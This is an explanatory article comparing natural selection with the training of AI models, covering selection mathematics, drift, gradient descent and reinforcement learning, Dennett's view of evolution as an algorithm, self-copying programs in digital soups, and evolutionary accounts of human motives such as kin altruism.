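# Evolution as an Algorithm, Human Motives, and the Comparison with Machine Learning

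## How do natural selection and the training of an AI model each work?

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences affect how many descendants each type leaves. Training turns a neural network with random settings into a working AI model. Many writers describe natural selection as an algorithm, roughly a mechanical procedure, that produces only more copies of whatever gets copied. Some use this description to explain why people want what they want, and others apply it to AI to predict what trained models will come to want. Both uses depend on how the two processes work.

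### Natural selection

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that influences how the offspring develop. An organism's full set of genes is its genome, and its body and behaviour are its phenotype. Genes exist in different versions, and new versions appear when a copying error (a mutation) changes the DNA. Variation means the differences between individuals, and heredity means the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents.

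The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, about wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups. The pups inherit the long legs and have the same advantage. Over many generations, the trait spreads from a few animals through the population.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled the argument down to three conditions:

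1. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies, physiology and behaviour.
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. In other words, fitness is heritable.

Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while these conditions hold. The conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so genes are not required. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, that strain's share still rises. Even molecules can meet the conditions. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let an enzyme copy RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and copying mistakes produced mutants. One mutant resisted a substance that slows the copying.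 With the substance present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

The conditions do not guarantee change, however. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, gives a counterexample in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Suppose taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring tend to be slightly shorter than their parents, while short individuals have offspring of their own height. The two effects can cancel and leave the population unchanged. Predicting how a population will change therefore requires a specific assumption about inheritance, and the simplest is that offspring are exact copies of their parents.

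Fitness measures reproductive success as the expected number of copies or descendants that a type leaves in a given environment. "Expected" here means an average weighted by probability. In Godfrey-Smith's example, an organism with a one-half chance of no offspring and a one-half chance of ten has an expected number of five, although it will never have exactly five. Some biologists also use "fitness" for the number of offspring an organism actually has, which they call realized fitness.

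### A worked example

Suppose a population has 1,000 individuals, 900 of type A and 100 of type B. Each reproduces asexually and without mutation, then dies. None migrate in or out. Type A has a fitness of 1.0 and type B a fitness of 1.1.

After one generation there are 900 A's and 110 B's, so B's share has risen from 10% to 110/1,010, or about 10.9%. The general rule, which Godfrey-Smith gives as the simplest mathematical model of natural selection, multiplies each type's share by its fitness, then divides by the sum of the results so that the shares again add up to one. For B, this gives 0.11/1.01, which is the same 10.9%.

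The ratio of B to A is easier to track than B's share of the population. It starts at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, because B's numbers grow by that factor while A's stay constant. B makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1 to 1, a ninefold increase. Since 1.1^23 is about 9, this takes about 23 generations. Reaching 90%, or a ratio of 9 to 1, requires another ninefold increase and so takes about 23 more.

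B's 10% fitness advantage increases its share by less than one percentage point in the first generation. The pace then changes, although the two fitnesses stay constant. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) uses a formula for this kind of case that gives a gain of 0.9 points per generation when B's share is 10%, 2.4 points when it is 50%, and 0.8 points when it is 90%. Change is slower when the population is nearly all A or nearly all B because there are few differences for selection to act on. A graph of B's share over time is a stretched-out S.

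### Drift

The example treats expected numbers as actual ones, which is reasonable only for a large population. In a small one, the shares of types can also change noticeably through drift, which is change caused by chance in who reproduces rather than by differences between the types.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* recommends an old illustration of drift, in which a blindfolded person draws balls from an urn of mixed colours. A large handful will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may not. If each small handful sets the mix for the next urn, the proportions change randomly from urn to urn, and one colour may eventually disappear.

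Chance of this kind can also eliminate the fitter type. Suppose the next generation has room for only ten individuals, and each place goes to a B with a probability of 10.9%, as the fitnesses in the example imply. The chance that no place goes to a B, and the fitter type vanishes in a single generation, is then about 32%. With room for 1,000 individuals, that chance is negligible. Philosophers disagree about what to call such a loss. John Beatty considers it more a matter of drift, because the outcome reflects the organisms' abilities so poorly. Roberta Millstein counts it as selection with an unlikely result, because the difference between the types was still affecting the odds.

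### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The AI models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which consist of many layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers supply examples rather than writing rules for the task by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes.

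The procedure measures how bad the mistakes are with the loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones. Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly shifting the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss.

A network that multiplies its input by a single weight is enough to show a step of gradient descent. Suppose the input is 1, the correct output is 3, and the weight starts at 1. The output is then 1, which is off by 2. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 4. The slope of the loss at this point is −4, so a tiny increase in the weight lowers the loss by about four times as much. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight by the size of the slope times the learning rate, a small number that engineers choose in advance. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.4 to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. A second step brings the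 weight to 1.72 and the loss to about 1.64. The steps get shorter as the error shrinks.

The learning rate has to be small because the slope applies only near the current weight. With a rate of 1, the first step would move the weight from 1 to 5, which is just as wrong in the other direction, and the next step would move it back.

The calculation gives a slope for each of a real network's many weights, and all the weights then change at once. To reduce computation, engineers usually estimate the slopes from a random sample of the training data at each step, which is why the standard method is called *stochastic* gradient descent. This makes the steps somewhat noisy, but each still follows a computed slope.

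### Pretraining on human text

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect a huge amount of material from the internet, much of it written by people, and train the network to predict it one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

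Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, explains the loss using the sentence about the quick brown fox. Given the first four words, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, "jumps". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a network that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.4 on this word. If it gave "jumps" a probability of one half, the loss would be about 0.7. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the training text.

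The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It can complete "The capital of Germany is" or write a whole article from its opening sentence. But it may also answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the training data. Developers therefore train it further in stages known together as post-training. One stage is supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss but a smaller, better collection of examples, such as questions followed by good answers.

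### Reinforcement learning

Another part of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes its own training text by answering a set of prompts. Each answer gets a score, called the reward, and training makes answers more likely in proportion to their reward.

RL changes the model's policy, which is the probability it gives each possible output for each input. A model whose policy puts 25% on the right answer to a sum will get it right about one time in four. The policy depends on the weights, so changing it means changing them, and RL does this by gradient descent too. Patel shows that little has to be added to supervised fine-tuning to do this. Supervised fine-tuning counts every example equally, while REINFORCE, one of the simplest RL algorithms, counts each example according to its reward. A bad example can count negatively, so that the training step makes that output less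 likely.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses a common training method that compares answers within a group. In one of its experiments, each training step samples eight answers to each of 16 arithmetic questions and rewards only the correct ones. Suppose two of the eight answers to a question are right and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The group's average is then 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. In the simplest version of the method, those differences set how much the step raises or lowers each answer's probability. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the differences are zero and the question has no effect on that step.

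Rewards come mainly from automatic checks and human preferences. A program can often check answers in mathematics or computer code, and training with these checks is called RL with verifiable rewards. Qualities such as helpfulness cannot be checked this way, so developers use RL from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers commonly train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model's score is then used as the reward.

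A model's weights change during training and then normally stay fixed while the model is in use, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains. For example, the ride-hailing company DiDi trained its dispatch system on records of past trips and then ran it with fixed weights.

### The parts that people pair

Several writers have matched parts of natural selection to parts of model training. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) pairs an organism's genes with a network's weights and biases (biases are further adjustable numbers), and sets the loss equal to negative fitness. Arthur makes the same change of sign, since lowering the loss is then the same as raising fitness. Soubki and colleagues, who study RL, loosely liken reward to an individual's expected number of surviving descendants.

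The population's counterpart in AI training is harder to identify, because ordinary gradient descent adjusts one network rather than many competing networks that reproduce at different rates. Soubki and colleagues treat the model's possible input-output pairs as the population, with each pair becoming more or less probable as training goes on.

| Natural selection | Training of an AI model | Reason for the pairing |
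|---|---|---|
| Genome | Weights | Each holds the accumulated result of earlier rounds |
| Fitness | Loss with the sign reversed, or reward | Each bears on which way the next change goes |
| Generation | Update | Each is one round of the process |
| Population of organisms | Possible input-output pairs | Each is a collection whose shares change |

These are only the usual pairings. People who reason from evolution to AI and their critics disagree mainly about how far each one holds.

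## In what sense is evolution an algorithm, and what does it copy?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for calling evolution an algorithm. An algorithm, as Dennett defines it in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), is a formal process that reliably yields a certain sort of result whenever it runs. Long division is one, and so is the procedure for putting a list of words in alphabetical order. Dennett picks out three features of algorithms:

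1. Substrate neutrality. Long division works equally well in pencil, ink or skywriting, because its power comes from its logical structure. The materials only have to allow the steps.
2. Underlying mindlessness. The whole procedure may be brilliant, but each step is simple enough for a machine to carry out.
3. Guaranteed results. Whatever an algorithm does, it does every time, as long as nothing goes wrong in carrying it out.

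Natural selection easily fits the first two. Lewontin's conditions don't specify a material, so RNA in a test tube can meet them just as wolves can. Darwin worked out what selection would do even though he didn't know about genes and had mistaken ideas about heredity. The steps are births, deaths and copying errors, none of which requires understanding.

Much of Dennett's argument depends on this mindlessness. His short essay *Evolution as Algorithm* (1995) contrasts skyhooks with cranes. A skyhook would be a mind-like power that produces design but did not itself come from mindless steps. A crane helps evolution produce design faster, and ordinary natural selection can explain how it arose. Dennett holds that the history of life needed only cranes.

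The third feature is harder to square with evolution, because chance can wipe out the fitter type.

### Chance and guaranteed results

Dennett's answer starts with an elimination tournament, which always produces one winner, whatever the game. What the winner is like depends on the game. If 1,024 people enter a coin-tossing tournament, someone is certain to win ten tosses in a row, although each entrant's chance is 1 in 1,024. The winner's record doesn't help predict the next toss. Winning a tennis tournament, however, is evidence of skill, so the winner will probably play well again.

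Even then the best player can lose. Suppose one of 1,024 tennis players has a 60% chance of beating any of the others. That player's chance of winning all ten rounds is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is about six times a coin-tosser's chance, but someone else still wins more than 99% of the time. The advantage shows up reliably only over many tournaments.

Dennett therefore says that some algorithms guarantee only that a result becomes more likely, which leaves room for drift. This guarantee also requires fairly constant conditions. If the rounds of a tournament are tennis, then chess, then golf, then billiards, the overall winner need not be especially good at any of them.

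A tournament only removes entrants, while evolution also multiplies the survivors. In *Is Evolution by Natural Selection the Algorithm of Biological Evolution?*, the computer scientist Richard Watson (2012) describes an operation that does both, called "compare and copy". It replaces the smaller of two numbers with a copy of the larger, so that 3 and 7 become 7 and 7. Repeated often enough on random pairs from a list, it fills the list with the largest number.

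### Replicators and vehicles

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins calls the things that multiply in this way replicators. His *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* (2015) describes a replicator as coded information that can influence its own chances of being copied. On Earth, nearly all replicators are genes, and the bodies that carry them are called vehicles. *Units and Levels of Selection* (2008) quotes Dawkins's 1982 definition of a vehicle as a fairly discrete thing that houses replicators and can be regarded as a machine programmed to preserve and spread them.

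An elephant is a vehicle. Its offspring are not copies of it, because each parent passes on only half of its genes. But a single gene can survive intact through many generations.

Dawkins uses the distinction to explain why the parts of a body work together. An elephant's genes all pass to the next generation by the same route, in sperm or eggs, so whatever helps one gene get passed on generally helps the rest. A virus in the elephant may leave in a sneeze, so its genes can spread even if the elephant dies.

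*Up the airy mountain*, the Irish Times review of Dawkins's *Climbing Mount Improbable*, summarizes the book's picture of DNA as a river carrying one message, "Duplicate Me". In this picture, elephant DNA amounts to a program for copying elephant DNA, and building an elephant is one long step in it. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) had already called people "robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes".

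Dawkins conjectures that complex life on other planets, if it exists, also came about because some replicators survived better than others, a view known as universal Darwinism. He argues for it by ruling out alternatives. In Lamarck's theory, for example, animals pass on changes they acquire through use, such as bigger muscles. Dawkins replies that this could not produce an eye even if such changes were heritable, because light passing through a lens does not make the lens clearer. Selection can improve any part, however deep inside the body, if a change to it affects survival or reproduction.

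Dennett and Godfrey-Smith disagree about whether a gene is a piece of DNA or the information that the DNA carries. Their exchange appears in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of a book by Godfrey-Smith. Dennett imagines a couple who have their genomes sequenced. A computer mixes the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, a laboratory builds DNA to match, and a child grows from an egg containing it. Both philosophers accept that the child is the couple's offspring, although no DNA passes from the parents to the child. Dennett concludes that heredity is a transfer of information. Godfrey-Smith says only that a structure in the parents has reappeared in the child, in this case with a computer's help. On both views, a sequence recurs from one generation to the next, even if the DNA itself is not passed on.

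### Describing, computing and aiming

Calling natural selection an algorithm makes it easy to confuse three claims: that an algorithm can describe it, that it computes something, and that its goal is copying.

The claim about description is correct, because the rule that updated the shares of types A and B in the earlier worked example is an algorithm and predicts what a large population will do. But the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski (2009), in *Is Evolution Algorithmic?*, objects that Dennett's three features fit nearly any process that one can describe by its function. Opening a can has all three, since it works with a hand-held or motorised opener, takes no intelligence, and gives the same result every time, but this doesn't make a can opener a computer.

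Dennett had already granted most of this. He wrote that any process can be treated as an algorithm, but that doing so explains something only in some cases. Surf sorts the sand on a beach by repeatedly lifting and dropping the grains, which explains why they are so alike in size. Repeated heating and cooling strengthens a metal blade because each round breaks up weak arrangements of crystals and lets better ones form. This explanation does not depend on the particular metal. Dennett claims that natural selection explains the antelope's speed in the same way. That is a substantial claim about biology, but the word "algorithm" adds little to it.

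Whether selection computes anything is a separate question. Miłkowski holds that a physical system computes only if, among other things, it has identifiable boundaries and outputs, and someone can write down the code it runs. He tries to write that code for evolution. Engineers who solve problems with artificial evolution use a loop that scores each candidate, keeps the best, alters them and repeats. A programmer has to supply the scoring function, and nature has none, because nothing in a forest stores a number for each wolf's fitness. Replacing the scoring line with "select naturally in the environment" only restates the theory. Miłkowski leaves open whether a particular case, such as bacteria evolving under antibiotics, could meet his standard. Existing computer models of such cases simulate evolution, but this does not show that the bacteria are computing.

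The claim about goals is false. In the worked example, B's share of the population rose only because B's left more descendants on average than A's did. Nothing in the population kept track of that share or acted to increase it. Types that are copied more become more common. Surf has no goal of producing even sand, either. Dawkins agrees, although he calls genes selfish. *Replicators and Vehicles* states that DNA is not "for" anything, and Dawkins calls the question "what would I do if I were a gene?" a personification that helps biologists reach the right answer.

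Godfrey-Smith thinks personifying genes does harm, because it encourages people to see plots and strategies behind every outcome of evolution. Dennett replies in his review that biologists of all kinds talk this way, including Godfrey-Smith, and that Godfrey-Smith gives no example of anyone it has misled. But Godfrey-Smith also describes an alternative, which is to imagine a population, add a mutation, and ask what would happen. This method doesn't assume that genes have goals, so a correct prediction made by imagining what a gene "wants" is not evidence that they do.

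Cells copy genes, and the algorithm is the pattern that this copying follows, so saying that the algorithm copies itself is also imprecise. The algorithm is distinct from the genes, just as the rules of a tennis tournament are distinct from the players.

### How much of evolution does the algorithm cover?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought Dennett's account left out too much. In a 1997 essay that Miłkowski quotes, Gould wrote that with the algorithm alone "you cannot grind out the contingent patterns built during the earth's geological history". Gould granted that selection yields some predictable results, such as wings in several separate groups of animals. But meteor impacts and other accidents also shaped life. Gould had argued earlier that if the history of life started again, humans would almost certainly not appear.

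Dennett accepts the point about humans. An algorithmic process can have produced people without being an algorithm for producing people, just as a coin-tossing tournament is not a procedure for making one particular entrant win. Miłkowski adds that a meteor could count as an input to the algorithm. In her *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also sees no conflict between a mindless process and a large role for accident, and she thinks Dennett was wrong to accuse Gould of wanting skyhooks. These replies defend the claim that evolution is mindless, but they do not address Gould's other point, that explaining the actual history of life takes more than natural selection.

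Watson makes a related objection from computer science. Many procedures sort a list by repeating a single operation, which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Bubble sort applies this operation to neighbouring numbers, while bitonic sort applies it in a more elaborate arrangement. For a list of 1,024 numbers, bubble sort takes about 524,000 comparisons and bitonic sort about 28,000. Someone who understood only the operation would not know which procedure was running, or how long a list it could sort in the time available.

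Natural selection could stand in the same relation to evolution. It certainly happens, and adaptation may be impossible without it, but the results may depend on how it is arranged, such as which individuals compete with each other. Watson does not identify the full algorithm, but argues that evidence for natural selection, however strong, cannot show that natural selection is the whole algorithm.

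### Selection without exact copies

Dawkins considers replicators necessary for evolution by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* notes that other accounts, including Godfrey-Smith's, require only reproduction. For example, if tall people have more children, and those children tend to be taller than average without matching either parent, average height will rise even though nobody's height was copied.

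Lewontin's conditions do not require genes to be copied. A defender of Dawkins can correctly answer that genes were still copied, but that is because of how heredity happens to work on Earth.

Godfrey-Smith prefers to treat the accuracy of heredity as a matter of degree, and as one of several scales on which a population can be more or less Darwinian. The cells of a human body are a marginal case because they vary and divide, but the body keeps them from competing much, except in cancer. But Dennett points out that when accuracy is very low, errors break adaptations down faster than selection can build them. So selection can happen without exact copying, but it probably needs nearly exact copying to produce something like an eye.

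Selection may not require reproduction. Suppose a riverbed holds 50 hard pebbles and 50 soft ones, and a flood destroys half the soft ones. Hard pebbles now make up two-thirds of the total, though no pebble reproduced. In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Capp and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of filtering deserves more attention in biology. Tumours, communities of microbes and the chemical networks that preceded life can keep their organisation for a long time without clearly reproducing as wholes. They call the process "selection for function", a term from earlier work by Wong and colleagues.

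Thomas and colleagues offer selection for function as an additional way to describe such systems, rather than as a rival to the standard explanation, and they accept that Darwinian theory already accounts well for many of the traits involved. The pebble example also shows the limits of persistence without copying. Each flood can only remove some of the pebbles already there. With copying, a useful change can spread to many individuals, and any of them may then acquire the next one.

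### Self-copying programs from random code

Computer experiments show that copying can begin without anyone programming it. In older work, such as Thomas Ray's Tierra, the researcher wrote the first self-copying program by hand and watched its descendants evolve. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started from random code, and self-copying programs emerged.

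The main "primordial soup" held 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and two of those copied a byte from one place to another. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran them as one, and split the result in half, so a running program could overwrite itself or its partner. The computer did not give the programs a task or score them.

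Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, and about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. Such programs were rarely present from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds. When the researchers planted a working copier in a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time, partly because other programs could destroy it before it spread.

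The result also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, no self-copying program appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by accident. A variant of the language allowed a 25-byte one, but that did not appear either.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Members of the same Google team have since qualified this. The 2024 experiments detected copiers only once they had taken over, but Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognises a single one. The interacting soup produced its first copier after about 5 million programs on average. Generating programs at random took about 29 million, but only 450,000 when half of the random bytes, on average, were instructions,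 and 94,000 after a further small adjustment. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a copier, but a copier needs it to spread, because a program that never meets another has nothing to copy itself onto.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that the system running the programs in these soups supplies much of the machinery for copying. Copy instructions already exist, and random changes only have to produce code that uses them to copy itself.

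### Copying and problem-solving together

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They filled 32 separate grids with a total of 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long and written in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Each grid had its own polynomial to compute, such as x² + 3. If a program gave the right answer for three random inputs, its chance of running with a partner rose from 30% to as much as 100%. The program still had to copy itself, and one that solved its task but could not copy itself was eventually overwritten by one that could.

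The test is an explicit scoring function of the kind Miłkowski says nature lacks. In this respect, the experiment is less like natural evolution than the 2024 soup was, but it can show how copying and usefulness affect each other. The paper reports four main findings.

Copying and problem-solving evolved together from random code, and often ended up in the same programs.

The tasks also changed how programs copied themselves. The first copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they multiplied. Later ones used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of the program free for the task. These took over even without tasks, because they survived mutation better, but they took over much faster with tasks. When the researchers removed that instruction and the instructions most like it, programs evolved a loop that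 copied one byte at a time. Without tasks, that change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

A penalty for long calculations led programs to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, the programs stopped early only when the part of the processor that held the test input was not zero. That part was always zero when a program ran with a partner, so these programs saved time on the test but did not stop early afterwards, when they had to copy themselves.

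The fourth finding supports Watson's point about arrangement. When all 524,288 programs worked on one polynomial at a time, they solved at most 15 of the 32, all among the simplest. When the same number of programs were divided among the 32 grids, and 5% of pairings chose a partner from the whole population, they solved many more. Programs that had solved an easy polynomial could spread to another grid and evolve into solutions to a harder one. With no exchange between the grids, they solved nothing harder than straight-line formulas.

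The population solved fewer of the harder polynomials when programs had to evolve their own copying than when the computer copied them exactly. With the computer doing the copying, all 32 bytes were free for the task.

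## How could selection for copying produce human motives?

Genes have no goals, but evolution can explain why the people who carry them want food, company, respect and much else. Cells use genes to make proteins, and the proteins affect how a body grows, including the nerve circuits that make some things pleasant and others painful. Mutations cause small differences in these circuits. If one version makes people eat whenever their bodies need energy, and those people leave more descendants than others, the genes that produce it become more common until nearly everyone has them.

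Even a small advantage is enough to make a type common, given time. In the earlier example of types A and B, a 10% advantage took B from a tenth of the population to nine-tenths in about 46 generations. A 1% advantage would take about 440 generations in the same simple model, or around 11,000 years if a human generation is 25 years.

The resulting drive does not have to be about descendants. An ancestor who simply wanted food would have eaten much the same meals as one who wanted food in order to have grandchildren. Wanting grandchildren would also have been a poor guide to what to eat, since nobody can tell from a food's taste how it will affect their number of grandchildren. Sweetness was a better guide because sweet foods usually contained energy. Sweetness is a proxy, something that correlated with fitness during selection and that people came to pursue for its own sake.

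### Proximate and ultimate causes

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. Shorter days had made the bird ready to migrate, and cold air had just arrived. Mayr called these proximate causes, meaning causes that acted on that bird at that time. The ultimate causes lie in the history of the species. Warblers eat insects, which are scarce in a northern winter, so birds that left in time survived and passed on the disposition to leave. A full explanation needs both kinds of cause.

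Two years later Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, distinguished four questions that a biologist can ask about any behaviour. They apply equally well to human tastes.

| Question | Kind of cause | An answer for the liking for sweet food |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | Proximate | Sugar activates taste receptors, which trigger reward circuits in the brain |
| How does it develop during life? | Proximate | Newborns already prefer sweet liquids, and experience later shapes which sweet foods a person likes |
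| How did it affect survival and reproduction? | Ultimate | It led ancestors to ripe fruit and other sources of energy |
| How did it arise over evolutionary history? | Ultimate | Humans descend from fruit-eating primates that probably had it already |

Parents who get up at night for a crying baby act out of love and worry. Natural selection may explain why they feel that love, but it does not follow that they are secretly acting on a wish to spread their genes. People sometimes draw that conclusion because they mistake an ultimate cause for a hidden motive.

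### Carrying out adaptations

An adaptation is a trait that a population has because it helped ancestors survive or reproduce by doing a particular job. A trait can be useful today without being an adaptation for that use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* gives the example of sea turtles, which bury their eggs with their forelegs even though forelegs are not an adaptation for digging nests. An adaptation can also stop being useful, as eyes did in cave animals that now have only remnants of them.

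John Tooby and Leda Cosmides helped to found evolutionary psychology, a research programme that looks for adaptations in the mind. *Read the Sequences*, an online collection of essays, quotes their view that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". Its example is the human sense of taste, which suits people who are close to starvation and eat foods such as apples and roast rabbit. People still have the same taste buds now that chocolate is cheap. Sexual desire likewise persists in people who use contraception.

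To explain why a woman salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would therefore ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism suited their ancestors' need for salt and its availability. They think it is a mistake to ask how salting her eggs increases her fitness.

A person can be described as maximizing fitness or as carrying out adaptations, much as a chess program can be described as trying to win or as executing instructions. Both descriptions can be useful, but they lead to different predictions when circumstances change. If sugar became harmful, someone who was maximizing fitness would lose the taste for it, while someone who was carrying out an adaptation would go on liking it.

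Evolutionary psychologists usually also claim that the brain is packed with problem-solving systems, each with its own concepts and decision rules (Cosmides and Tooby, 2013). This does not follow from the point about chocolate, because a few simple drives and a general ability to learn could be adaptations too. The philosopher David Buller compares the mind to the immune system, a single general system that produces a specific antibody for each new germ.

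### Hamilton's rule

Helping others is harder to explain than eating, because it can leave the helper with fewer descendants. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when genes for helping can spread anyway.

Suppose a rare version of a gene makes its carriers help their full siblings. Each time a carrier helps, it has one fewer child and the sibling has three more. The sibling has a one-half chance of having inherited the same version from the same parent. On average, carriers therefore gain 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 children through the sibling and lose 1 through the helper, a net gain of half a child. Only about half of a carrier's children inherit the version, but this halves the gain and the loss alike, so the version still spreads.

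This is an instance of Hamilton's rule, which is that a gene for helping spreads when relatedness times benefit is greater than cost, or rB > C. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings, so helping a half-sibling in the same way would bring a gain of only 0.75 against a cost of 1, and the gene would become rarer. For first cousins r is 1/8, so the benefit would have to exceed eight children for the gene to spread.

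Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely a relative is to have the version than a random member of the population, so it can be one-half between full siblings even though any two people have nearly identical DNA. Suppose the version makes up 40% of the copies of that gene in the population, and the helper has two copies of the version. Among the helper's full siblings it will make up 70% on average, which is halfway from 40% to 100%. Helping random strangers would benefit the version only in proportion to the share it already has, so that share would not grow.

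Inclusive genetic fitness extends the idea of fitness in the same way, to an individual's whole effect on the spread of its genes, with effects on relatives weighted by relatedness. The simple calculation leaves some things out, such as possible competition for food between the extra nieces and nephews and the helper's own children.

Animals don't have to do this arithmetic for the rule to hold. But a disposition to help will spread only if the help goes mostly to relatives, and animals can't see relatedness directly.

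### Cues that stand in for relatedness

In 1891 the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together feel little sexual attraction to each other as adults. Early support came from an Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated people who had shared a nursery seldom married each other. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, tested a broader version of the idea on people with ordinary siblings. They reasoned that the same estimate of relatedness should affect both helping and sexual aversion.

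They predicted that people use two cues to recognize siblings. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, who in ancestral conditions was almost certainly a sibling. Younger children cannot have seen this happen with an older brother or sister, so the predicted cue for them was the number of years the two had lived together before adulthood.

More than 600 people, mostly in their late teens and early twenties, answered questions about their families. In the altruism survey, 154 reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Another group ranked 19 acts, including consensual sex between a brother and sister, by how wrong they were. Others rated or ranked their disgust at imagined sexual contact with a sibling. Nearly all the women gave the highest possible disgust rating, so the researchers analysed only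 the men's ratings.

They counted the maternal cue as present if a participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same mother. The table gives the correlation between years lived together and each outcome, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Sibling pairs | Maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
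| Altruism | 287 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 74 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust rating (men) | 246 | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Disgust ranking | 243 | 0.33 | −0.10 |

When the maternal cue was present, altruism was high however long the two had lived together. When the cue was absent, altruism depended on how long they had lived together, and 14 to 18 years had about the same effect as the cue.

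Beliefs about who was a genetic relative mattered less. The number of years spent together predicted most of the outcomes even after the researchers adjusted for these beliefs. It also predicted altruism and aversion towards siblings whom participants believed to be adoptive or step-siblings. So a woman can know that her stepbrother isn't genetically related to her and still feel towards him much as she would towards a brother.

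Moral opposition to incest rose with the number of years people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not of the same sex. This counts against the alternative explanation that traditional families both stay together longer and disapprove more of incest, although the same-sex comparison had only 30 people.

The study is correlational, and a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in altruism. Lieberman and colleagues accept that people may be responding to other cues that closely track the two they measured. Later findings are mixed. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, also found evidence for the maternal cue. But among men without that cue, aversion was stronger in those less than about three years apart in age from their sister, which suggests that early childhood matters most. Lieberman and colleagues had found that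 total years together mattered more than the age at which they began. In a small sample, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that years spent with a same-sex sibling had an effect but years spent with an opposite-sex sibling did not, the reverse of the 2007 pattern. The claim that people respond to childhood cues is fairly well supported, but it is less certain which cues matter and how much.

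### Testing explanations about the past

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned in 1979 that many evolutionary explanations are just-so stories, like Kipling's tales of how the leopard got its spots. Someone notices a trait, imagines how it might once have been useful, and treats the matter as settled.

Research on attraction shows why critics apply the warning to motives. The psychologist Devendra Singh asked men to rank drawings of women and found that they preferred waists about 0.7 times as wide as the hips. Singh explained the preference as an adaptation for choosing fertile partners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other researchers have since reported conflicting results. Buller and the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd also argue that even finding a preference in every society would not show that selection produced it.

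The kin-detection study answers part of this criticism. Its theory predicted in advance that the maternal cue would largely override years of living together, and that prediction could easily have failed. But the study tested only how living people respond, so the claim that selection produced those responses is still an inference.

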